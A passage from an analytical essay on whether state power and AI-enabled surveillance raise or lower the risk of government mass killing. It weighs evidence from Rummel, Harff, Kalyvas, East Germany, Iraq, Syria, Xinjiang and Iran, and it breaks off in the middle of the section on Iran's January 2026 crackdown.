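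Butcher and colleagues extended Wayman and Tago's analysis to cover 1946 to 2016, using newer measures. They compared other regimes with closed autocracies, which do not hold multiparty elections for their leaders, and accounted for wars, coups, wealth and population.

| Perpetrators | Odds of a new episode in an electoral democracy, compared with a closed autocracy |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 times as high |
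| Governments | About a quarter as high |
| Rebels and other armed groups | More than 9 times as high |

The governments of electoral democracies were much less likely than those of closed autocracies to begin a targeted killing. Electoral democracies look more dangerous when all perpetrators are combined because the total then includes killings by rebels.

The article states that regime type had no significant association with killing by governments, but its own results show statistically significant lower odds for electoral democracies. For liberal democracies, which also have strong courts and civil liberties, the model produced a very large negative estimate with an even larger margin of error. This usually happens when a group has no cases at all, so probably no liberal democracy in the data began a targeted killing of this kind. Rummel would have predicted that result, even though it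 counts as statistically insignificant.

Butcher and colleagues also matched their episodes to Wayman and Tago's original data for 1949 to 1987 and found no link with democracy, autocracy, military rule or communism. That test appears to have combined governments with rebels, so it is weak evidence of how regime type affects killing by governments.

Democracy may protect against mass killing only near the top of the scale. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, studied 163 massacres in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998. They divided their observations, each covering one country in one decade, into quarters by level of democracy. Massacres were rarest in the most democratic quarter and most common in the next one down. In the nineteenth century, more democratic countries were more likely to commit massacres, many of them in colonies.

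Wealth makes these results harder to interpret, because rich countries also tend to be democratic. Hoeffler points out that democracy was no longer significant in this study once the model included income. But Easterly and his co-authors warn that authoritarian governments can more easily keep massacres out of the historical record, which would make democracy look less protective than it is.

### Power as a permissive condition

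Harff called power a permissive condition for mass violence, meaning that it allows rulers to kill but does not give them a reason to. Such a condition should often be present without any killing, so her example of Saudi Arabia counts only against Rummel's slogan that absolute power kills absolutely.

Sri Lanka is a more serious counterexample, because its government was democratic. In 1989 the JVP, a Marxist movement among the Sinhalese majority, was close to overthrowing the government. By January 1990, military and police death squads had killed between 13,000 and 30,000 JVP members and suspected supporters.

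Rummel could reply that the death squads were an island of power within a democracy, and in Sri Lanka there is some evidence, apart from the killing itself, that limits on power had weakened. In Harff's account, the government authorized the squads in September 1988 but made little use of them until July 1989, when it gave the military a free hand. The killings then increased rapidly, as Rummel's mechanism would predict. But the government was also in the most danger then, so we can't tell from this case whether the lifting of limits or the threat from the JVP mattered more.

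In 2003 Harff gave democracy more credit than her later verdict suggests, writing that even partial democratic institutions "all but eliminate the risk" that armed conflict will lead to geno-politicide. Her model does not support such a strong claim, because replacing autocracy with democracy in a country with all six conditions would lower the estimated probability only from 90 to about 72 percent.

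A permissive condition can still be a risk factor, but its importance depends on which other conditions are present. In Harff's model, autocracy adds about 6 percentage points to the risk in a failing state with no other risk conditions, and 19 points in one that also has much upheaval and little trade. Assessors should therefore worry most about an increase in a government's power when its rulers already have a motive to kill.

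### What the narrow lists leave out

Rummel's best defence is that narrow datasets exclude the deaths that total control makes possible. A government can starve a province through quotas only if it controls the harvest and can stop people leaving, and it needs a system of camps to work hundreds of thousands of prisoners to death. Harff counts such deaths only when they result from a policy to destroy a group, as in Cambodia. Butcher and colleagues count only direct killing, and they left out Angola's civil war partly because disease and starvation caused most of the civilian deaths.

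Under the power thesis, regime type should matter most for these slow, administrative deaths, so a weak effect on the remaining deaths doesn't refute it. Harff's statistical test begins in 1955 and Wayman and Tago's in 1949, so both also exclude some of Rummel's most important cases, Nazi Germany and most of Stalin's rule.

But the broad definition favours Rummel's thesis. Under his neglect clause, a government with little control over food may have as many deaths from hunger as one with more control, yet not commit democide. Part of the link between power and democide therefore comes from the definition, and a critic could fairly say that Rummel's list is as biased towards his thesis as the narrow lists are against it.

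Testing massacres, deaths in camps and deaths from famine separately would help to settle the matter. This is possible for many regimes because Rummel's records often divide the toll this way. Existing results suggest what these tests might show. On Rummel's broad list, killing was related to how deeply a state controlled society, and formal limits on its rulers mattered little, but those limits did matter on Harff's list. *From Repression to Genocide* (Gates and Aydin, 2008) reports that limits on executive power were particularly effective in reducing mass killing, whereas mass political participation on its own made governments more likely to target civilians.

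Constraint may therefore matter most for the deliberate destruction of groups, while control over society may matter most for deaths from hunger, labour and detention. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies covered different periods and used different methods.

### Consequences for judging AI-enabled control

None of these studies tested surveillance directly. Butcher and colleagues found that governments of richer countries were less likely to begin targeted killings. They suggest this may be partly because such governments have the intelligence and security services to deter or defeat rebels without mass murder. Easterly and colleagues point out that technology and better organization also make mass killing easier, and suggest that institutions may determine how a government uses them. AI could help governments defeat rebels without mass killing, but it could also make mass killing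 easier.

Under Harff's model, AI-enabled control might prevent some crises while making the remaining ones more dangerous. Suppose that 100 crises would normally occur in countries with much upheaval and little trade, and that each has an 11 percent chance of leading to geno-politicide, so about 11 would. If surveillance halved the number of crises but also weakened constraints on government enough to turn these countries into autocracies, the chance would rise to 30 percent, and about 15 of the 50 crises would lead to geno-politicide. The halving is invented, but the example shows why a fall in unrest doesn't prove that a system has made people safer.

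The evidence supports treating AI-enabled control as a risk factor for killing directed at a group mainly where it weakens constraints on the government. A democracy can lose those constraints within a year, as Chile and the Philippines did, and a new ruler would inherit whatever control system the democracy had built.

Control is more directly dangerous when people die from deprivation, because the control itself can cause the deaths. A system that decides who may buy food, travel or leave a camp can kill without a civil war, a rival faction or a plan to destroy any group. Most of the narrow datasets would miss such deaths, so their weak results for regime type are not a good reason to discount the risk.

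## East Germany, Iraq and Syria: what better information does to state violence

Better surveillance might make mass killing less likely. According to the substitution argument, most rulers want obedience, and many kill in large numbers because they don't know who is working against them. A government that can identify its opponents can arrest, threaten or bribe them, or kill a few and leave their neighbours alone. If that is right, AI-enabled control may reduce the risk of mass killing rather than increase it.

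Information could reduce killing in two ways. Rulers who know who is guilty have less reason to punish everyone who might be guilty. They can also deter people with milder penalties. If the police catch only 2 percent of the people who print illegal leaflets, the government has to threaten something terrible to deter the rest. If cameras and phone records let the police catch 80 percent, the threat of losing a job may be enough. Both effects depend on rulers wanting people to comply, because rulers who want to get rid of a group can use the same information to find its members.

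### Why armies punish whole villages

The argument draws mainly on research on civil war. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2006) calls violence selective when the perpetrators try to establish individual guilt, and indiscriminate when they punish people by association, such as everyone in a village. More than once in occupied Athens, after someone killed a German soldier, a patrol went to the scene, arrested the first fifty people who walked down the street and shot them.

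Kalyvas, a political scientist, argues that killing of this kind usually backfires in a civil war because obedience no longer keeps anyone safe. According to a German report from the occupied Soviet Union, the average citizen believed that people who stayed with the Germans would eventually be shot by one side or the other, while those who joined the partisans might survive. In Poland, members of the resistance were in some ways safer than people who kept out of trouble, because they had better identity papers and an organization that could hide them or bribe officials.

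Armies punish whole groups anyway because it takes less effort. Selective violence requires names. These usually come from local people, who will talk only to an army that controls the area well enough to protect them. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that indiscriminate violence is more likely when one side is far stronger than the other, or when resources and information are scarce. Most armies eventually switch to selective violence.

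This theory applies to fewer cases than the substitution argument needs. Kalyvas calls the claim that indiscriminate violence backfires a conjecture, because researchers lack controlled comparisons of places with and without such violence. The claim also depends on frightened people having a rival to turn to, and he accepts that random terror may work for a dictator who has none. He also excludes campaigns to exterminate or expel a group, including the Holocaust and many of the other cases that matter most here.

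Kalyvas also expects an army to kill selectively most often where its control is dominant but incomplete. Where control is total, few people dare to help the enemy, so the army has little reason to kill selectively. An army that starts out ignorant and steadily learns more may therefore kill more people selectively at first and fewer later.

### The decline of open terror

Dictators have become less openly violent in recent decades. In *Informational Autocrats* (2019), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman collected data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years, and compared them by the decade in which they took office.

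| Share of leaders | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| Accused of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

Killing fell even more steeply among leaders who faced no civil war or major insurgency. Guriev and Treisman think the data understate the decline, because human rights groups now record far more than they did in the 1970s, though rulers have also become better at hiding killings, which could have the opposite effect.

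The decline fits the substitution argument but doesn't test it, because Guriev and Treisman did not measure surveillance. In their account, recent autocrats survive mainly by manipulating the news so that citizens think them competent, and visible brutality would spoil that impression. Guriev and Treisman give most weight to rising education, which makes crude repression less effective, and less to surveillance technology, which helps the police find troublemakers before they act. They come closer to the substitution argument when explaining older dictatorships, where they argue that rulers who had little chance of detecting disloyalty compensated with horrific punishments.

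A threshold of ten killings a year is also a poor measure of mass killing, since a ruler responsible for eleven deaths counts the same as one responsible for 100,000. Guriev and Treisman therefore also cite the share of non-democracies in which the state was carrying out a mass killing of at least 1,000 noncombatants, which fell from 33 percent in 1992 to 12 percent in 2013.

Some recent autocrats are still very violent. Guriev and Treisman estimate that Bashar al-Assad, who ruled Syria until December 2024, averaged nearly 1,500 political killings a year up to 2015. He took power in 2000 and the uprising against him began in 2011, so the average spreads a few years of mass killing over fifteen. In 2010 his record would have looked fairly mild. A ruler's low death toll before any serious challenge is weak evidence of how he will respond to one. The data also end before China's mass detentions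 in Xinjiang and Iran's mass shooting of protesters.

### East Germany

East Germany's government watched its people unusually closely. Its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, opened mail, listened to conversations and secretly searched homes. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators (informers), according to BStU, the federal agency that kept the Stasi's files after reunification. The country had about 16 million people, so there was about one full-time employee for every 175 people and one informer for every 85. Gieseke, in *The History of the Stasi*, calls it the largest secret police in the world relative to population by the 1980s.

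Even the number of Stasi informers was uncertain for years after the files opened. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs had raised the figure for 1989 from 174,000 to 189,000. He also estimated that 620,000 people had informed for the Stasi during its existence.

East Germany's early years were its most violent. In 1950 courts in the town of Waldheim convicted more than 3,000 people in hurried trials, and in 1953 Soviet troops crushed a workers' uprising. Fricke, a journalist whom the Stasi kidnapped from West Berlin in 1955, writes that such extreme abuses of the law stopped after the later 1950s.

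The Stasi changed its methods again in the mid-1970s, when the West was paying closer attention to East Germany. According to *Zersetzung* (2024), by Brandenburg's commissioner for dealing with the communist past (LAkD), the party still meant to persecute its opponents but wanted the persecution to look less public and brutal. Under a 1976 directive, officers were to make greater use of *Zersetzung* (decomposition), which meant creating and exploiting conflicts among opponents.

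The method needed detailed personal information. Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records, describes how officers investigated a target's family, friends and colleagues, then wrote a plan of action. They might spread a mix of true and false rumours, arrange for the person to fail at work, or send anonymous letters that made members of a group suspect one another. Erich Mielke, the minister, told officers in the *Stasi Guidelines on the Development and Management of "Operational Cases"* (1976) to establish "who is who?" in the areas they watched and to stop hostile acts before they happened.

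East Germany is therefore a documented case of a government choosing to replace open repression with covert control based on surveillance. But *Zersetzung* mostly replaced arrest and prosecution, because the government was by then executing very few people for political offences. The directive shows that information can replace prison, but not that it can replace mass killing.

The German parliament's research service collected estimates of deaths from political persecution in East Germany between 1949 and 1989 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021, *Zur Zahl der Todesopfer aufgrund politischer Verfolgung in der DDR*).

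| Cause | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Attempts to cross the border between the two German states | 270 to 1,303 |
| Death in custody | Several hundred to 2,500 |
| Execution for political offences | 52 to 72 |
| Murder by the Stasi | About 50, including failed attempts |
| All causes | Several hundred to about 4,000 |

Counts of border deaths vary partly because researchers disagree about whom to include, such as refugees who drowned at sea though no guard touched them. Chronik der Mauer (2020) lists 140 deaths at the Berlin Wall. It separately counts at least 251 travellers, most of them elderly, who died around the time of an inspection at a Berlin crossing, mainly of heart attacks.

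Even 4,000 deaths over forty years, in a population of roughly 17 million, would be one person in 170,000 a year. Rummel's rate for communist China was one in 952 a year. A table on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, apparently taken from Rummel, gives East Germany a much higher toll of 70,000. But that count starts in 1945, and according to Soviet records about 43,000 people died in Soviet prison camps in the occupation zone before 1950. The later decades contributed very little to any of these totals.

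East Germany is a problem for a simple reading of the power thesis. It had no competitive elections, no independent courts and secret police in every factory, yet it killed few of its people for thirty years. Rummel could answer that totalitarian regimes kill most when they are new, and East Germany's violent early years fit that answer. But the answer also implies that deep control can coexist with little killing for a generation.

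Surveillance was only one possible reason for the restraint. Several hundred thousand Soviet troops protected the government until 1989, so it had less need to terrify people. Millions of discontented citizens had left before the Wall went up in 1961. Later, the government also had a financial reason to keep political prisoners alive. According to Fricke, West Germany bought the freedom of 33,755 of them between 1963 and 1989.

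The timing also fits the substitution argument poorly. The worst violence ended in the 1950s, but most of the Stasi's growth came later. It had only about half as many employees in 1970 as in 1989. Stalin's death in 1953 and the changes that followed in Moscow better explain the early decline in killing.

East Germany killed few people, but by the usual estimate it held about 200,000 political prisoners over the life of the state. That figure is rough because, according to LAkD's *Politische Haft* (2024), the party refused to treat political prisoners as a separate category and classed them as criminals alongside murderers and burglars, even though the Stasi knew exactly who they were.

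### Iraq under Saddam Hussein

In *State of Repression* (2018), the political scientist Lisa Blaydes argues that Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq punished individuals where it had good information about a community, and punished the whole community where it did not. She studied Baath Party records that the United States obtained after the 2003 invasion.

Saddam Hussein's government knew most about the Sunni Arab areas around Tikrit, his home region. Many officials came from there and could find out who had deserted or joined a plot. The government knew least about the Kurdish north, where much of the population spoke a different language and guerrillas controlled mountain districts that officials could barely enter. It destroyed villages there and punished families for what their relatives had done.

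Blaydes argues that this collective punishment strengthened the loyalties the government feared. Kurds who had not supported the guerrillas learned that the government would treat them as enemies anyway, so they had less reason to cooperate with it. Less cooperation meant poorer information, which led to more collective punishment. Better information at the start might have prevented some of that punishment, and the Iraqi case supports that part of the substitution argument well.

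The worst killing is harder to attribute to a lack of information. In the Anfal campaign of 1988, Iraqi forces attacked rural Kurdish areas with aircraft, chemical weapons and ground troops. Human Rights Watch estimated in 1993 that the campaign killed 50,000 to 100,000 people. Soldiers took many of the victims alive. Guards held them in camps, separated the men from the women and children, and loaded the men onto trucks bound for mass graves.

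By then the government had its captives' names and plenty of time to find out which of them had fought. An order from June 1987 shows that it had already decided not to make that distinction. The government told the security services to interrogate anyone they captured in the prohibited zones, and to execute those aged 15 to 70 after obtaining any useful information. It had prohibited these areas because it could not control them. Once it held the people who lived there, it killed them for where they had lived. Better files would probably have helped it find those who had escaped.

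A national census in October 1987 made the policy easier to carry out. Officials announced that anyone who missed it would lose Iraqi citizenship, and people in the prohibited zones could register only by leaving them. The census separated Kurds who had come under government control from those the army could treat as outlaws.

How a ruler organizes the security services also affects what they know. Sheena Chestnut Greitens, another political scientist, argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that dictators must choose between guarding against a coup and guarding against popular unrest. To guard against a coup, a ruler creates several rival agencies and fills them with people from a trusted group, so that no agency can overthrow him alone. A single agency that recruits widely works better against popular unrest.

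Greitens found that fragmented and socially exclusive security services were more violent. Such services have poorer information, because rival agencies keep it from one another and officers from one small group have few contacts outside it. They also have worse incentives, because agencies compete to look tough and officers feel little connection to the people they hurt. In Taiwan, violence fell after Chiang Kai-shek unified the security services and they began to recruit more native Taiwanese. In the Philippines, it rose as Marcos divided a fairly unified force and relied increasingly on men from his own region.

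These comparisons within one country are useful because much stays the same, but a handful of cases can't rule out other causes. Iraq fits the pattern. Saddam had several overlapping security agencies, and Sunni Arabs with ties to Tikrit held many of the senior posts.

Greitens found that broadly recruited security services have better information and are less willing to kill, both because their officers have ties to the population. AI-enabled phone tracking and face recognition could give a narrowly recruited, loyal force much of that information without the ties. Such a force might then make fewer mistakes about whom to punish but remain as willing to punish severely.

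### Syria

The most direct evidence about digital surveillance and killing comes from Syria. In February 2011 the government unblocked Facebook and YouTube, which gave activists a way to organize and the police a way to watch them. The political scientist Anita Gohdes has studied how state violence differed depending on whether people had internet access.

Gohdes first studied complete shutdowns, comparing daily counts of documented government killings with records of nationwide internet outages from March 2011 to September 2013. EFF, a digital rights organization, reports that killings rose sharply just before and during the outages. She concluded that the government used the shutdowns to gain a tactical advantage during attacks. The shutdowns did not cause all the extra deaths, because the army had probably already planned the attacks.

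In *Repression Technology*, Gohdes (2020) then asked whether internet access affected the type of killing. She argues that when people are online, the government can learn whom to target from what they write and whom they contact. This should help the government most in areas it does not fully control, where it has few other sources. When the government cuts access, it disrupts the opposition but also loses this information.

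To test this, Gohdes sorted more than 60,000 records of killings by the government into targeted killings, such as the execution of a particular activist, and untargeted ones, such as deaths from shelling. She did this with software that learned from examples she had labelled. Many deaths went unrecorded, so she also estimated their number from the overlaps between different groups' lists of victims, as Peru's truth commission had done.

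Gohdes compared Syria's governorates, or provinces, over time. In early results, she reported that about one killing in four was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, and fewer than one in ten where there was no access (Gohdes 2014). This large difference is in the direction the substitution argument predicts.

However, both figures are shares of the dead, and the substitution argument is about how many people die. Suppose the government kills 1,000 people in a province without internet access, 80 of them in targeted killings. If access returns and the total falls to 400, with 100 targeted, information may have saved 600 lives. If the total stays at 1,000 and 250 are targeted, it has saved nobody and has helped the government find 170 more of the people it was looking for. In both cases, the targeted share rises from 8% to 25%.

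Even with full internet access, about three in four killings were untargeted. The Syrian government could read people's messages but still shelled their neighbourhoods. It had the artillery and wanted to drive rebels out of whole districts, and knowing who the rebels were did not make shelling less useful for that purpose.

The comparison also leaves cause and effect uncertain. Connections were more likely to fail, or the government to cut them, where the fighting was heaviest, and heavy fighting brings shelling. Gohdes compared the same places over time and accounted for other differences between them, but nobody assigned internet access at random. In *Repression in the Digital Age*, a review of her later book, abuaardvark describes another reason shutdowns and violence may coincide. Rulers may cut the internet when protests threaten to get out of hand, and by then they may already be prepared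 to use mass violence.

In her summary of the book for the CPH Tech Policy Brief, Gohdes expects governments to use online surveillance to support targeted violence, and to restrict internet access during mass repression. Syria's government did both in the same war, and Gohdes does not claim that surveillance makes governments gentler.

### Long lists and old registers

The most direct test of whether digital repression replaces violence would be whether governments that use more of it kill fewer people. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, found that autocracies which had increased digital repression since 2000 also tended to increase torture and the killing of opponents. This doesn't prove that the technology caused the violence, since both may have been responses to growing opposition, but it does count against the claim that autocrats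 generally use the technology to replace violence.

Selective killing can also happen on a huge scale if the list of targets is long. Kalyvas cites an estimate that the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, assassinated as many as 50,000 people one by one over a decade and a half. In Syria, Amnesty International estimated in 2017 that the government had secretly hanged between 5,000 and 13,000 prisoners at Saydnaya prison in a little over four years. The guards knew who each prisoner was, and most of the victims were civilians whom the authorities believed to be opponents.

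Stalin's police executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and they had files on many of them. David Shearer's *Policing Stalin's Socialism* (2009) describes how the police had spent years registering the population and building card indexes of suspect groups, such as former kulaks (peasants whom the state had classed as rich) and people with criminal records. When Moscow set each region a quota of enemies, local officers took names from the indexes. The records made it easier to kill people for belonging to a category, whatever they had done.

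AI could make the list longer. Software can search every message in the country for signs of discontent, far more than secret police could read. It will also make mistakes. Suppose a country of 50 million people contains 10,000 active opponents, and a system correctly classifies 99 percent of the opponents and 99 percent of everyone else. It finds 9,900 of the opponents but wrongly flags about 500,000 other people, so only about one in fifty of those flagged is an opponent.

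A government that killed everyone on that list would be killing almost at random, but the public might not realize it. Kalyvas notes that people respond to violence according to whether they believe it is selective. If citizens trusted the software, the killing could frighten them into obedience as effectively as if every victim had been guilty. The ruler would then avoid the main disadvantage of indiscriminate violence.

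Information also outlasts the government that collected it. Dutch municipalities recorded each person's religion in population registers kept for ordinary administration. After Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, it ordered Jews to register, and Dutch officials could check the forms against these records. Dutch identity cards were unusually hard to forge, and from 1941 Jews' cards carried a large J. About 102,000 of the 140,000 people whom the occupiers classed as full Jews died, or 73 percent, compared with about 40 percent of Jews in Belgium and 25 percent in France.

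The registers were only one reason for the difference. The sociologist Marnix Croes showed in a 2006 article that survival rates varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although all of them kept registers. Survival seems to have depended a good deal on how hard the German police in each area hunted for people in hiding. But the resistance thought the records dangerous enough to set fire to Amsterdam's population registry in March 1943. The fire destroyed only part of the files, and the Germans shot twelve of those involved.

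Rwanda's identity cards had a similar history. The Belgian colonial administration introduced cards that stated the holder's ethnic group, and later governments kept them. In 1994 militiamen at roadblocks used them to pick out Tutsi. In both countries the authorities collected the information decades before anyone used it for extermination, so the restraint of the government that builds a database is weak evidence of how its successors will use it.

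There is less evidence that surveillance helps regimes last, which would give them more years in which to kill. Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors found that autocracies which relied on digital repression faced fewer protests. Guriev and Treisman found that less violent rulers more often left office without exile, prison or death, but that finding is about what happened to them afterwards, not how long they ruled. East Germany had the largest secret police in the world relative to its population, yet its government fell in 1989, within weeks of the first mass protests. Its security forces had the names of many of the organizers, but when about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, the commanders did not order their men to shoot.

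## Xinjiang and Iran: mass detention and mass shooting under digital surveillance

China and Iran both watch their people through cameras, phone data and face recognition, and neither has courts, elections or a press that could stop its rulers from killing. Yet they have used their power differently. In the north-western region of Xinjiang, China has detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims since 2017, but outsiders have documented few deaths. In Iran, security forces killed thousands of people during protests in January 2026, most of them apparently within two days.

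### How a flag leads to a detention

Police in Xinjiang run a central surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and flags people for officials to investigate. The most detailed account of how it works is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organization obtained the phone app through which officials use the platform, and a German security company reverse-engineered it. The researchers had no password and could not see the central system, but the app's code showed what officials had to record and which behaviour they had to investigate.

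The platform draws on street cameras, some with face recognition, and on devices that log the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives data from checkpoints, from the gates of schools and housing compounds, and apparently from parcel deliveries. Officials also visit people at home and enter details as small as the colour of a car and a person's exact height. The system links everything to the person's identity number. Separately, the authorities have taken DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65.

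The platform then flags people whose behavior differs from what its designers treated as normal, such as those who use more electricity than usual, carry a phone registered to someone else, or leave their home area without police permission. The app also lists 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp, and treats avoiding the front door as a warning sign. Some people come under suspicion because of their relatives. For example, an officer may have to investigate a woman because her brother has a new phone number.

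Officials question the people the system has flagged, check their phones and report back. The authorities also use the system to list people for officials to evaluate for detention. People who are not sent to the camps may still be unable to leave their village, enter public places or travel abroad.

Leaked documents show how often a flag led to detention. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials detained about two in three of them, sending 15,683 to camps for "education and training" and placing 706 in criminal detention. The Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker took from police computers and a group of news organizations published in 2022, include reasons for individual detentions. According to the BBC, police treated a phone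 that had run out of credit as a sign that its owner was trying to evade surveillance.

None of this required advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seemed to consist of simple rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. The work took many people. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the platform's demands. But the app dates from 2017, and AI has improved so much since then that the app's simple rules are a poor guide to what Chinese police can do now.

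The app also scored the officials who used it on how well they completed their tasks, and let their superiors follow their work. Since the authorities were also detaining officials they thought disloyal, an officer who quietly skipped investigations risked detention. During Mao's famine, some local officials had saved lives by evading orders. The platform made such evasion harder, so it weakened a constraint on the government as well as increasing its capacity for control.

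### How many people the authorities detained

Human Rights Watch cites estimates of up to one million people in the camps. Adrian Zenz, who has done much of the research on these numbers, first estimated between several hundred thousand and just over a million, then raised his upper figure to 1.8 million in 2019. That year a senior US defence official said the number was probably closer to three million, but gave little explanation.

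The police files allow a better estimate for one mostly Uyghur county, Konasheher. Zenz calculated from them that about 22,800 people there were in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018, more than 12 percent of the county's adults. The same rate across Xinjiang would mean over 1.2 million detainees, but the regional rate was probably lower because repression was harshest in the south, where Konasheher lies.

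Many detainees later went to prison. Xinjiang's prosecutors reported in 2022 that they had charged 540,826 people since 2017. China describes the camps as vocational training centres and said in December 2019 that all trainees had graduated. It has never published how many people the camps held.

The Chinese government has also claimed that its systems target terrorists "with precision". By its own count, it arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and 2019. Even if all of them were terrorists, a camp population of one million would be 77 times as large. This counts against the substitution argument, since the government of Xinjiang knew a great deal about its people and punished a large part of the population anyway. The argument fits the evidence on killing better, because the government relied on detention rather than massacre.

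### Few documented deaths and a collapse in births

Some detainees have died. In 2019 Radio Free Asia quoted a police officer who said that at least 150 people had died in one camp in Kuchar county during the second half of 2018. Former detainees have described deaths from torture and lack of medical care, and relatives abroad have learned of other deaths. The police files include an order to shoot detainees who ignored a warning and kept trying to escape. But the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel that held hearings in London in 2021, found no evidence of mass killing.

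The documented deaths number in the hundreds, but the true toll could be much higher. When Rummel had no death records for Tito's camps, he assumed that at least 1 percent of prisoners had died each year. If the camps in Xinjiang held a million people for two years, that rate would give 20,000 deaths. No evidence shows that many deaths, and the case of Yugoslavia shows the danger of filling gaps with an assumed rate. But foreign investigators can't rule out a toll that high, because they have had no free access to the camps or to death records. The democide toll should be recorded as a documented minimum with an unknown upper limit.

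In an assessment of Xinjiang published on 31 August 2022, the United Nations human rights office found serious violations and concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. It could not confirm the total number of detainees, but concluded that arbitrary detention had been widespread at least from 2017 to 2019. In a reply of over 100 pages, China rejected the assessment as the product of lies by anti-China forces and defended its policies as a lawful response to terrorism that had protected the rights of all ethnic groups.

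The office also found credible signs that officials had used coercion to limit births. Xinjiang's official birth rate fell from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019. In a population of about 25 million, that is roughly 190,000 fewer births a year. In 2018 doctors in Xinjiang carried out 243 sterilizations per 100,000 people, compared with 32 in China as a whole. China attributes the fall in births to later marriage, better education and the equal enforcement of family planning rules that had been laxer for minorities. Those causes may explain part of the fall, but they are unlikely to explain why the rate dropped by about half in two years.

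The Uyghur Tribunal based its finding of genocide on the prevention of births. Under the genocide convention, preventing births is genocide only if the aim is to destroy the group, and whether China had that aim is disputed. The US government declared the treatment of Uyghurs a genocide in January 2021, although *Foreign Policy* reported that State Department lawyers thought the evidence was strong enough to prove only crimes against humanity. The UN office did not use the word genocide for Xinjiang.

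Democide counts only deaths, so a million detentions and several hundred thousand prevented births add nothing to China's total. An analyst who used only democide figures could therefore conclude that little harm had occurred in Xinjiang, one of the most heavily monitored places in the world, and that AI-enabled control had made the region safer.

### Surveillance and protest in the rest of China

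Xinjiang is an extreme case, but two statistical studies show what digital surveillance has done across China. In a 2021 article, the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell which citizens are dangerous has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by paying for schools and clinics that both loyal and disloyal people use. If surveillance identifies the most determined opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

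Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a digital surveillance programme that reached Chinese counties at different times. He compared changes in counties after they received the system with changes in other counties over the same years. If police spending rose by 20 percent in counties with the new system and by 12 percent in the others, for example, he would attribute the difference of 8 percentage points to surveillance. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which may not be true if the government gave the system first to places where it expected trouble.

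Xu found that surveillance increased police spending and arrests of political activists, and reduced the provision of public goods. He did not study killing, but his result is relevant to Rummel's neglect clause. A government that no longer needs the goodwill of most citizens has less reason to look after them, including those who depend on it for food or medicine.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied protest more directly by combining news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest with nearly three million government procurement contracts. Local police bought more face recognition after unrest. Police might also buy cameras where they expect protest, so the economists tested the technology's effect using the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what police had already bought. Weather that normally encouraged protest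 led to less of it in places that had already bought more of the technology.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison between cities, and it suggests that face recognition helps local governments prevent protest. It doesn't show whether people stopped protesting because the police arrested the organizers, because they were afraid, or because officials dealt with their complaints earlier. The study also covered years in which no protest threatened the central government. Fewer protests give the police fewer occasions to shoot, but the decline is little help in predicting what a government would do if a large uprising began anyway.

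The technology also has a weakness that more data won't remove, which Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it flags them. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, whose treatment may turn others against the government.

Suppose a city of one million people contains 1,000 serious opponents. With a strict threshold, the system catches 400 of them and flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. With a looser threshold, it catches 900 and flags 5 percent of everyone else, or about 50,000 people. The police find 500 more opponents, but they also harass about 49,000 more people who have done nothing. Citizens make the problem worse by wearing masks and using coded language, and local officials add to it by manipulating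 the figures their superiors use to judge them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments therefore swing between tightening control and suddenly loosening it. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years, nationwide protests broke out in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation. The example shows that too much control can backfire even in China, but it is weaker evidence about prediction, because the lockdowns mostly confined whole districts and did not depend on anyone's risk score.

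Xinjiang is a harder case for their argument. Official documents there said that everyone who "ought to be taken, should be taken", which amounts to choosing a very low threshold for detention and accepting the errors. The dilemma restrains a government only if the people it wrongly punishes, or their sympathizers, can retaliate. Uyghurs are a small minority in China, and the authorities had locked up many of those who might have organized a protest.

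### The killings in Iran

Iranians began protesting on 28 December 2025 after the national currency suddenly collapsed, and the protests soon spread across the country. More than 40 people had died by 7 January, according to Global Issues' *Fact-finding mission urges Iran to end protest violence and restore internet* (2026). On the evening of 8 January, the authorities shut down internet and mobile connections. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, said there were credible reports that security forces had orders to carry out a "decisive" crackdown without restraint.

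The worst killing seems to have happened that night and the next day. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the UN Human Rights Council later in January that the crackdown appeared to be the deadliest in Iran since the 1979 revolution. UN Geneva (2026) cites reports that security forces fired on protesters with assault rifles and heavy machine guns.

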